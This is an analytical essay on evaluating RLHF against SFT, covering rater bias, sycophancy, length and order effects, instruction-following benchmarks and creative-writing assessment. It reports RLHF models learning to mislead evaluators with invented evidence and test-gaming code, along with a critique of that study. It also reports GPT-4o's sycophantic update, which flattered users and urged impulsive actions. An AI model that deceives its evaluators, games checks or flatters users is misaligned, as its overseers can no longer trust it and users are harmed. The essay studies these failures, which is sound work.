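A rater who doesn't know the answer has to judge a response partly by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether this makes people miss errors. They began with 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some from reference datasets and the rest from four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each response contained.

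Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less. A single quality score can therefore hide serious mistakes, especially ones that take effort to find.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad impression of a response can affect how raters score its other qualities. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither judgment should depend on the prompt. They seem to have found more faults in the response because they had already decided it was bad.

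For the main experiment, the researchers changed the style of responses with hidden instructions:

- *High assertiveness*: respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable.
- *Low assertiveness*: respond cautiously, defensively and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic.
- *High complexity*: use long words and technical terms, as an expert would.
- *Low complexity*: use short words and simple language, as if talking to a child.

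Five models produced 1,500 responses in total. Three separate groups, who couldn't see the instructions, judged the responses' overall quality, their errors, and their assertiveness and complexity. Because a change of tone might also change the number of real mistakes, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Compared with the researchers, crowdworkers missed factual errors and misstatements of the request, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Complexity barely changed the crowdworkers' estimates, although the researchers counted fewer factual errors in complex responses.

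Across all responses, quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations can't show the direction of the effect, since a good answer may also sound more confident. The comparison of error counts is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone, although they did the expert checking themselves.

The study's evidence about RLHF is much weaker. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which had RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. But it also had a different base model and training data, and the researchers call the result preliminary. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose Command 52B was the most modest model for its quality.

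#### Wrong answers that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF models with their SFT starting points on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to look for errors.

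| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

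Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training explain much of this result. The reward model for the question task wasn't given the story, so it couldn't reliably tell a correct argument from a plausible one. Chandna and colleagues also found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. This left the model little chance of learning to be right, though it could still learn to persuade. When the critics corrected these problems in the version based on Arena votes, they found no evidence for the original claim.

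The critique substantially weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, though evaluators still approved more wrong answers from these models. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence "is not comprehensive", and they reran only one of the three settings. The programming result may still hold, but its reward came from two simple tests chosen to imitate how the evaluators checked code, not from a model of human preferences. It shows that training against a weak check can produce answers that pass similar checks by people. When Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong.

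Anyone comparing RLHF with SFT can make the same measurement by including some questions with known answers and counting how often raters approve a wrong answer from each model. If raters approve more of the RLHF model's answers but the two models are equally accurate, its higher win rate doesn't come from more correct answers.

### Agreement with the user

People generally like to hear that their ideas are good, so a model trained on their ratings can earn higher scores by agreeing with them, a habit known as sycophancy. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The update had done well in tests with users before its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts,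 fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first account of the problem, in which the company explained that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to guide its models and had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. A user may give a thumbs-up to encouragement today and regret following it next month. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. The company promised to change its training and system prompts and give users more ways to adjust the model's behavior.

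The episode is good evidence that users' immediate approval can reward the wrong behavior, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy adds to a win rate. It also involved one update to a finished product, not a comparison of RLHF with SFT. A contractor reading a stranger's prompt has less reason to enjoy the model's praise than the person who wrote the prompt, so sycophancy probably affects comparisons more when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do on Arena.

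A simple test is to change only the user's stake in a request. One version says "Here is a poem I wrote" and the other says "Here is a poem I found". If a model praises the poem in the first version and criticizes it in the second, it is responding to the user as well as the poem. An experimenter can count how often each model's verdict changes, then ask someone else to judge which feedback fits the poem better.

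### Answer order

The first answer a rater reads can set the standard for the second, and a tired rater may not read the second carefully. If 58% of raters prefer whichever of two equally good answers comes first, a model whose answers always come first will beat an equally good model 58% of the time.

The evidence that answer order affects people's judgments is mixed. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the answers swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators who expressed a preference chose answer A over answer B in 58–64% of cases on every question except safety. Order could explain this, or the better models may have appeared as A more often. The AI judges, by contrast, clearly favored the first position, and only about 65% of their verdicts stayed the same after a swap.

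Order is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a random order favors neither model on average. Repeating comparisons with the order swapped, which helps detect guessing, also shows how large the order effect is.

### Correcting for style

Experimenters can't randomize length in the same way, because the models determine how long their answers are. One option is to compare only pairs of answers with similar lengths. This is easy to explain, but it discards data and may leave an unusual set of prompts. Two models will often write equally short answers when asked for the date of an event, but answers of very different lengths when asked how to plan a wedding, so the matched pairs may provide little evidence about open-ended requests. Another option is to give both models the same word limit, which controls length in advance but also tests whether they follow it.

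A stratified analysis keeps all the pairs and reports the win rate separately for each range of length differences. For example, if raters choose the RLHF answer in 65% of pairs where it is longer and 45% where it is shorter, and it is longer in 80% of pairs, the overall win rate is 61%. The separate rates show that the lead depends partly on length, but they don't show what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal.

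A regression can estimate that. Let $d$ be $+1$ when the RLHF answer is longer and $-1$ when it is shorter, and fit

$$P(\text{RLHF wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \gamma d)$$

The two rates in the example give $\alpha \approx 0.21$ and $\gamma \approx 0.41$. Setting $d = 0$ gives $\sigma(0.21)$, or about 55%, so the RLHF model still leads at equal length, but with just under half of its original 11-point advantage. The estimated effect of length alone is $\sigma(0.41)$, or 60%, the same preference as in the example at the start of this section.

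Arena's style adjustment applies the same idea to many models at once, with several features of style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k (f_{A,k} - f_{B,k})\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $f_{A,k}$ measures feature $k$ of model A's answer, such as its length or number of headings, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight in the votes. The fit estimates the scores and weights together, and the ranking uses only the scores.

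Regression works best when style varies a lot within and between models. If one of two models nearly always writes longer answers, the votes contain little information about which answers people would prefer at equal length, so the estimate depends on the formula being right. This would be a problem on WebGPT, where SFT and RLHF answers rarely had similar lengths. Regression also adjusts only for measured features, so controlling for the number of words and headings doesn't correct for false confidence or flattery.

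Developers can instead try to prevent the problem during training. Singhal and colleagues tested several ways to discourage long answers, and none worked on all three datasets. A direct length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of them. On the third it shortened the answers, but AI judges preferred the ordinary RLHF model 56% of the time. Rescaling the reward worked better on WebGPT, where it cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 and the resulting model won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary one.

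They got their most encouraging result by balancing the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting model wrote shorter answers than even the SFT model, and the judges preferred it to the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. The same method failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Apparently the reward model had learned very little from the WebGPT preferences apart from length.

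The order of training stages can also limit the damage. In Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues ran the stage that used a preference reward last because they considered that reward the easiest to exploit. This shortens the time the model spends training on that reward.

Asking raters a separate question about accuracy helps, but only if they can answer it. In the English results of *PRIMEAPE*, annotators favored longer answers overall but not when judging truthfulness. They could spend up to 15 minutes checking facts, and the guidelines told them to reject questions that needed specialist knowledge. Hosking's crowdworkers also had separate questions about errors, yet a confident tone still misled them. For difficult questions, it seems better to give the accuracy check to different people who have relevant knowledge, sources and enough time, and who don't also have to choose a favorite.

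### When style is part of the quality

The main objection to these corrections is that users care about style. Someone cooking from a recipe may be better off with numbered steps, and someone learning about a disease may want a longer explanation. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal because a longer answer may be more informative. On this view, a model that learns to write fuller, better organized answers has improved, and correcting for length and formatting misrepresents what users would choose.

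In many cases, adjusting for length removes part of a real improvement, because better content made the answer longer. Suppose an SFT model gives a cake recipe without an oven temperature, and RLHF teaches it to include one. The new recipe is longer because it is more complete, but a regression that measures only length will attribute some of the benefit of adding the temperature to length.

Word counts don't show whether extra length is padding or useful information, but an editor can tell. The editor could shorten the longer answers without removing any useful information, then ask new raters to compare each original with its shortened version. If the raters prefer the original, they value its fuller style; otherwise, the extra words added nothing for them. The balanced Stack data suggests that some of the length from ordinary RLHF was unnecessary, since a model trained without the length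 bias wrote less and won more often, at least with AI judges.

The defense of style is much weaker for confidence and flattery, because preferences that depend on a mistake are poor evidence of quality, even when raters report them honestly. A user can see that an answer has a list and decide whether she likes it, but she can't tell that a confident statement is false, and she would probably change her verdict if she found out. Someone who enjoys being told that his business plan is brilliant would probably change his verdict too if he lost his savings on it.

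The raw win rate is therefore the better guide to which model people would choose, style included, provided they can judge its answers. To tell whether training improved anything besides the measured features of style, the adjusted rate is more useful. A developer deciding which model to release might reasonably care more about the raw rate, but a researcher claiming that RLHF made a model more creative needs the adjusted rate as well.

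## Following instructions: preference against checked compliance

A win rate doesn't show whether a model did what the user asked, even after a correction for style. People also use "following instructions" to mean three things. One is understanding the request, which means attempting the right task. Another is meeting explicit constraints, such as a word limit. The broadest is giving a generally helpful answer, including things the user wanted but didn't mention.

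Suppose a user asks for a note thanking a neighbor for watering the plants. The note must have exactly three sentences, mention the tomatoes and contain no exclamation marks. One model writes:

> Thank you for watering my plants while I was away. The tomatoes look healthy. I appreciate your help.

Another writes:

> I came home expecting a row of brown sticks and found a jungle. The tomatoes have doubled in size, and I suspect they now prefer you to me. Thank you for looking after them in that awful heat. Please come and take a bagful before they reach the roof.

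Both notes address the request, but only the first meets all three constraints. The second is one sentence too long. Many raters would still prefer the second, and they may be right, since the neighbor won't care about the sentence limit. But a rater who sees only the prompt can't know whether the note has to fit on a small card, in which case the user would have to shorten the second one.

A program that checks the constraints would fail the second note, but it would pass a three-sentence recipe for roasting tomatoes, even though it isn't a thank-you note. Overall preference can hide a broken constraint, and a constraint check can miss a complete misunderstanding of the request.

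### What InstructGPT's raters reported

Ouyang and colleagues asked raters separately whether each answer attempted the correct instruction and whether it followed explicit constraints. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both, but this comparison, like the overall win rates against GPT-3, doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. The paper shows the SFT and RLHF results only as bars without printed values, and each bar averages three model sizes. Readers can estimate the gap between SFT and RLHF from the graph, but they can't tell whether it varied with model size.

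The paper also reports that InstructGPT did worse when a prompt contained several constraints, such as "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France". It struggled with some single constraints too, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. Prompts with several constraints are harder partly because each constraint is another chance to fail. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all three constraints in a prompt 73% of the time, and all six in a longer one only 53% of the time.

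Human feedback may have caused one of the other failures. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, listing several possible answers when one was fairly clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to favor hedging in general.

There is better evidence that InstructGPT understood requests. It could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is bad for safety, but it suggests the model acted on the request. These results don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT either, though *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025)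 cites an earlier finding that RLHF generalizes better than SFT to new kinds of prompt.

### Checking answers with programs and checklists

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a test that needs no raters. It has about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as length, format and required keywords.

Even these checks involve some choices. If an email must end with a particular postscript, a model may write the right words in bold, and the symbols that mark bold text will prevent an exact match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a looser one that ignores some formatting.

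How the results are added up matters more. If a model gets ten prompts with three constraints each and breaks one constraint in each of five prompts, it meets 25 of the 30 constraints, or 83%, but fully satisfies only half of the prompts. If the five failures fell in two prompts, it would still meet 83% of the constraints but fully satisfy 80% of the prompts. The prompt-level score is usually closer to what a user cares about, since an answer that breaks one requirement may need redoing. With 500 prompts, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so small differences between models can easily be due to chance.

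Developers can also train on the types of constraint that IFEval uses. A newer test, IFBench, adds 58 constraints of other types to see whether the skill carries over, and often it doesn't carry over well. The final 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 85.8 on IFEval but 32.3 on IFBench. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists IFEval among six tests whose text overlaps with Olmo 3's training data by 7–30%, which is another reason to trust IFBench more.

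Many requirements are too subtle for a program. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a human-annotated test of complex instructions in conversations of several turns, scored against a checklist. Suppose a user mentions a shellfish allergy, asks for a dinner menu within a budget, and later asks for a different dessert. The checklist might ask whether the final menu:

- avoids shellfish
- stays within the budget
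- has a new dessert
- keeps the other courses

A menu that meets all but the first of four requirements scores 75% if each requirement counts separately and zero if it must meet them all. A person or an AI judge has to decide whether a fish stew contains shellfish, so this check is less objective than counting sentences, but the judge still answers a narrow question instead of choosing a favorite response.

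### Which training stage improves compliance

Some open recipes include scores after each training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports them for its Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and its Instruct models, which answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relied mainly on verifiable rewards.

| Olmo 3 model | IFEval: SFT → DPO → RL | IFBench: SFT → DPO → RL |
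|---|---:|---:|
| 7B Think | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 |
| 7B Instruct | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.8 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 |
| 32B Think | 83.7 → 82.3 → 89.0 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 |
| 32B Instruct | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised all eight scores, in some cases by more than 13 points. DPO lowered five and raised three, mostly by amounts small enough to be noise. But DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's IFBench score by 6.6 points, so preference tuning can sometimes help with constraints.

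In another experiment on the 7B Think model, reinforcement learning directly after SFT, without DPO, raised the IFEval score from 77.9 to 82.8. The model that also had DPO scored 82.3. These scores come from single runs, but they suggest the improvement didn't depend on preference tuning.

The weak effect of DPO is a little surprising, because its pairs seemed suitable for teaching compliance. For the Think models, the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model that scored 87.4 on IFEval, and the rejected ones from a tiny Qwen model that scored 62.3. In a development run, DPO on pairs like these cut the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2, although it raised the average over all tests. Perhaps few of the prompts contained checkable constraints, so the model being trained mostly learned other differences between the two Qwen models.

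The preferences also didn't come from people. An AI judge picked the better answer in some of the Instruct models' pairs, and in the Think models' pairs the larger model's answer was assumed to be better. The Olmo results are therefore evidence about preference tuning in the broad sense. Human comparisons that focused on broken constraints might work better.

AlpacaEval gave very different results for the same stages. Many developers use it to test instruction following. An AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, here with a correction for length. DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval win rate from 42.2% to 69.7%, while its IFEval score fell 0.4 points. Reinforcement learning then lowered the win rate to 59.8% but raised both the IFEval and IFBench scores. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval would conclude that DPO greatly improved instruction following and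 that reinforcement learning damaged it.

The conflict also appeared within training. When the Olmo team trained a model on IFEval-style constraints alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. For the final models, they mixed in other tasks, including general chat rewarded by an AI judge's score, which kept both scores high. So the last stage didn't use only checkable rewards, though those probably drove the gain in compliance.

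The previous generation of Olmo had a similar last training stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which uses Tülu 3's set of tests, reports consistent improvements from verifiable rewards at two model sizes, though not specifically in following instructions.

#### Before and after RLHF in Rufus-Air

Rufus-Air allows a more direct comparison, because Chang and colleagues gave instruction following and RLHF separate stages.

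| Test | Before instruction training | After instruction training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 | – | – |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 | – | – |
| Multi-challenge (conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 | – | – |

The instruction stage raised the model's IFBench score by 14 points, and the RLHF stage raised it by 0.7. But RLHF made the answers more appealing to an AI judge, raising the model's win rate on the hard prompts in a newer version of ArenaHard from 83.1% to 89.1%.

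Chang and colleagues didn't design the RLHF stage to improve compliance. They left out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints. Two earlier attempts, one using prompts from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and the other using an unfiltered set of older prompts from Anthropic, had made instruction following worse. This is good evidence that an ordinary reward model is poorly suited to training chat models to follow detailed constraints, but one trained specifically on such cases might do better.

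The instruction stage used stricter rewards. Besides the single prompts described earlier, it included 13,000 conversations in which a language model played a difficult user who added requirements, changed earlier ones and tried to distract the assistant. Programs checked the requirements they could, an AI judge assessed the rest, and the assistant earned a positive reward only if it met every requirement.

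When the checklist contained only required items, the final answers became shorter, because padding could break a constraint. When Chang and colleagues added optional items, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to satisfy as many items as possible. A checklist can therefore favor long answers, as human raters can.

Reasoning seems to help with compliance as well, since it gives a model a chance to plan details such as the number of paragraphs before it answers. The instruction stage worked better on a model that had already been trained on reasoning problems than on the SFT model, especially for AdvancedIF's complex requests. Karouzos and colleagues found that stopping Olmo's Think models from writing out their reasoning lowered IFEval accuracy by about 8%.

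SFT also contributed much. The Rufus-Air SFT model scored 57.8 on IFBench before any reinforcement learning. GLM-4.5-Air, a finished chat model that another developer built from the same base model and trained with reinforcement learning, scored 33.6. Good SFT examples can matter more for compliance than whether a model has had reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning from the SFT examples

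Reinforcement learning can also raise compliance without human preferences or programmed checks. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, built a reward from ordinary SFT data. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and earns a higher reward for those whose meaning is closer to the example answer $y^*$:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert \, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}$$

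Here $E$ is a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues used this method, RLSR, both in place of SFT and after it, with 100,000 examples from each of two datasets. These are the scores for one dataset, Tülu, with the larger of the two models they tried for $E$:

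| Base model | Test | SFT | RLSR alone | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 58.4 | 13.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama 8B | AlpacaEval | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 56.7 | 55.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen 7B | AlpacaEval | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 32B | IFEval | 68.2 | 65.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 32B | AlpacaEval | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |

The paper's full title says that RLSR "outperforms SFT in instruction following", which in these results is true on AlpacaEval but false on IFEval. The Llama model trained with RLSR alone won more of its AlpacaEval comparisons than the SFT model, yet its IFEval score was below even the base model's 18.0. The reward probably caused the low IFEval score. Two essays on the same subject have similar meanings whether they have three paragraphs or four, so a model could earn a high reward without learning to write the number of paragraphs requested.

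On the other dataset, RLSR alone beat SFT on IFEval for both Qwen models but failed again with Llama, scoring 17.9 against SFT's 46.2. Replacing SFT with RLSR therefore looks risky for following constraints, at least with some base models.

Using reinforcement learning after SFT worked much better, raising IFEval by 7 to 13 points with the Tülu data. The SFT model had already learned something about constraints, and training on its own answers may have made it more reliable. But the combined models also had more training than the SFT models, and the experiment didn't test a model with a similar amount of extra SFT. Even so, reinforcement learning improved both compliance and AI-judged quality without anyone choosing between two answers.

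### Attractive answers that disobey

Human comparisons would be a better guide to compliance if judges reliably noticed when an attractive answer broke the instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this called LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers. Only one answer in each pair follows the instruction.

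In 319 of the pairs, the researchers tried to make the wrong answer tempting. For the largest group, they paired an instruction with a similar but clearly different one. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger source answered the similar one. The judge had to choose between a plain answer that followed the original instruction and a polished one that didn't. The researchers kept the pairs that most often fooled ChatGPT, then checked them by hand.

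| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Tempting pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two human experts (agreement with each other) | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt (accuracy) | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt (accuracy) | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences (accuracy) | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on AI preferences (accuracy) | 68.0% | 31.1% |

Both reward models came from the AlpacaFarm project, and they did worse than chance on the tempting pairs. The researchers had selected pairs that another AI judge got wrong, so this result doesn't show that the models would usually prefer the disobedient answer in ordinary use. But their 70% on ordinary pairs is also poor, and Chang and colleagues still had trouble with a newer reward model in 2026.

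Telling GPT-4 to prioritize following the request faithfully raised its accuracy on the tempting pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Asking it to explain its reasoning as well lowered the figure to 76.6%, because the explanations often focused on the more attractive answer's superficial strengths. GPT-4 is an old model, and today's best AI judges would probably do much better, but a judge with a vague prompt may still reward the wrong thing.

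The human result is encouraging because it shows that careful people can agree on which answer follows an instruction better when asked to judge that. But the experts had co-written the paper, and they judged only 80 pairs. Zeng and colleagues believe that people, too, often favor the more engaging answer, but they didn't test paid raters who were choosing an overall favorite.

Anyone running a human comparison can test this by recording the rater's choice along with whether each answer passed every check. Imagine a comparison on 200 prompts that contain constraints:

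| Which answer passed every check | Pairs | Raters chose the RLHF answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 90 | 54 |
| Neither | 40 | 24 |
| Only the RLHF answer | 30 | 27 |
| Only the SFT answer | 40 | 20 |

Raters preferred the RLHF model's answer in 125 of the 200 comparisons (62.5%), but it met every constraint on only 60% of the prompts, compared with 65% for the SFT model. In 20 pairs, raters chose an RLHF answer that broke a constraint over an SFT answer that met them all. Asking the raters about those 20 choices would show whether they missed the mistake or, as with the four-sentence note to the neighbor, saw it and still preferred the answer.

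## Creative writing judged one piece at a time

Psychologists usually call a piece of work creative if it is both new and valuable. This definition excludes a page of random letters, which has no value, and an exact copy of a Chekhov story, which isn't new. What counts as valuable depends on the task, since a story should be worth reading and an invention should work. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses these two criteria for short stories, and *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) adds surprise as a third.

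A preference vote doesn't measure newness or value separately. Suppose raters care about both but give novelty less weight, so that they choose story A over story B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta_v + 0.3\,\Delta_n)$$

where $\Delta_v$ is A's lead in value and $\Delta_n$ its lead in novelty. If A is ahead by 1 in value but behind by 1 in novelty, it wins $\sigma(0.7)$, or about 67%, of the votes. If it is ahead by 0.4 in value and by 1 in novelty, it also wins 67%. The votes can't distinguish a polished, conventional story from one that is slightly better and much fresher. ChatGLM's large gain on creative writing prompts, for example, would be possible even if RLHF had made the model's stories less original.

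### Rating originality and quality separately

The obvious remedy is to rate originality and quality separately, and the results can differ. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares stories that models wrote after getting all the instructions at once with stories they wrote after getting them in pieces. In 180 pairs where both stories followed the instructions equally well, automated scores for craft were the same on average, but the stories written from instructions given in pieces scored 0.36 points higher for originality.

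Automated scores are a doubtful guide to originality, though. Across all the pairs in that study, they slightly favored piecemeal instructions on originality. People who rated 50 of the pairs favored the alternative by 0.19 points, with an interval that just included zero. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger conflict. People rated stories by human writers and language models on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. They found the two groups largely indistinguishable, apart from small leads for the AI stories in authenticity and elaboration, whereas an AI judge strongly favored the AI stories.

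The wording of the question matters for AI judges too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asks models which of two stories is "more creative" and, separately, which is "better". In a pilot, a basic check of the judges' competence worked with "better" but failed with "creative", so the researchers used "better" for that check. The paper also reports that post-training makes a model's stories more predictable. That would count against the stories if they were judged on surprise, though a predictable story can still be good.

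In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) assessed the pleasantness and originality of poems separately. They found that aligned models, meaning ones tuned for chat, tended to favor pleasant writing over original writing. An overall vote would hide this difference. However, comparing base models with finished chat models can't show whether SFT or RLHF caused it.

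Experts can also score each piece against a written scale. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) gave trained annotators a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic writing, 2 meant competent but predictable writing, and 3 meant creative writing good enough to publish. This is much clearer than asking which piece someone likes. But the scale combines quality and originality, so annotators can reward originality only when the piece is also competent, and a wildly inventive story with a broken plot has no natural score.

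Separate scales for quality and originality would solve that problem, but one rating may influence the other if the same reader gives both. Hosking's crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers down for unrelated faults, and a reader who enjoys a story may similarly overrate its originality. It seems safer to have one group of readers rate quality and another rate originality. The second group should know the kind of writing well, because a plot can look original to someone who hasn't seen it before.

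### Preference training on creative tasks

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write short Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Trained evaluators scored each greeting from 1 to 3 on five qualities and accepted it if the weighted average was at least 2.

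| Training added to the chat model | Accepted, popular occasions | Accepted, other occasions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| SFT | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with an AI judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with an AI judge, no SFT | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Wei and colleagues describe the rise from 86.2% to 91.2% as a gain of 5.8%, which is the relative increase. The absolute gain is 5 percentage points, compared with 32 points from SFT. Every rate in their results is a multiple of 0.2%, which would fit 500 greetings per test. With 500 greetings, the 5-point gain would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

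The result is weak evidence about creativity. Creativity and language quality each made up 30% of the score, and emotional resonance, cultural fit and richness of content made up the rest. A greeting with the lowest possible mark for creativity, the highest for language and a 2 for everything else would average 2, so the evaluators would accept it. A model could therefore raise its acceptance rate by writing more fluently without becoming more creative.

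The feedback came from language models rather than people. Some argued for and against each greeting, and others weighed the arguments to produce the preference data. The AI judge worked best without SFT beforehand, whereas training with the reward model converged only when SFT came first.

#### Training on creativity ratings

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained models on human judgments of creativity. They collected more than 200,000 human responses to psychologists' creativity tests, each rated by at least two people. They fine-tuned two small chat models on 5,275 of the responses, then trained them with DPO on 42,058 pairs in which the preferred response had the higher creativity rating.

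They also changed how much each pair counts in training, by multiplying its DPO loss by

$$w = \lambda_d \delta + \lambda_n \nu + \lambda_s \xi + \lambda_q \gamma$$

where $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are automated scores for the preferred response's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and each $\lambda$ sets how much one score matters. If only novelty matters, a pair whose preferred response scores 0.9 for novelty has nine times the weight of a pair whose preferred response scores 0.1. The scores are crude. Surprise, for instance, measures how improbable another language model finds the text, so a garbled sentence could score very well.

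People compared pairs of sentence completions and chose the more creative one, without knowing that AI had written them. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat the SFT model, an ordinary DPO model, the original chat model and GPT-4o. A model trained for quality as well did slightly worse. The new models beat the SFT model by an especially large margin.

This is the most direct human evidence here that preference tuning can make individual pieces more creative than SFT does. But the test had only 320 comparisons on four prompts, divided among five versions of the new method and four rivals. With about 16 comparisons for each pairing, even a 75% win rate would have a confidence interval of roughly 54% to 96%. The test also didn't compare ordinary DPO with SFT. It supports training on creativity ratings, which differs from the usual RLHF on general preferences.

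#### A model that judges its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, ran a much larger human test but used no human judgments in training. The model Qwen3-4B wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the model compared every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, which left the model less time to exploit flaws in how the judge applied any one criterion.

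The method relies on judging being easier than writing, which was also Meta's explanation for the success of RLHF. Motwani and colleagues turn this idea into something they can measure. If a judge picks one of two stories by the same model, the average gain in quality over taking a single story is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the two stories and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the stories always differ by 10 points and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gain is 1 point. There is no gain if the judge is only guessing, or if the two stories are equally good. When Motwani and colleagues let Qwen3-4B choose the best of several of its own stories, a stronger AI judge preferred the chosen ones, so the model could recognize better stories than it usually wrote.

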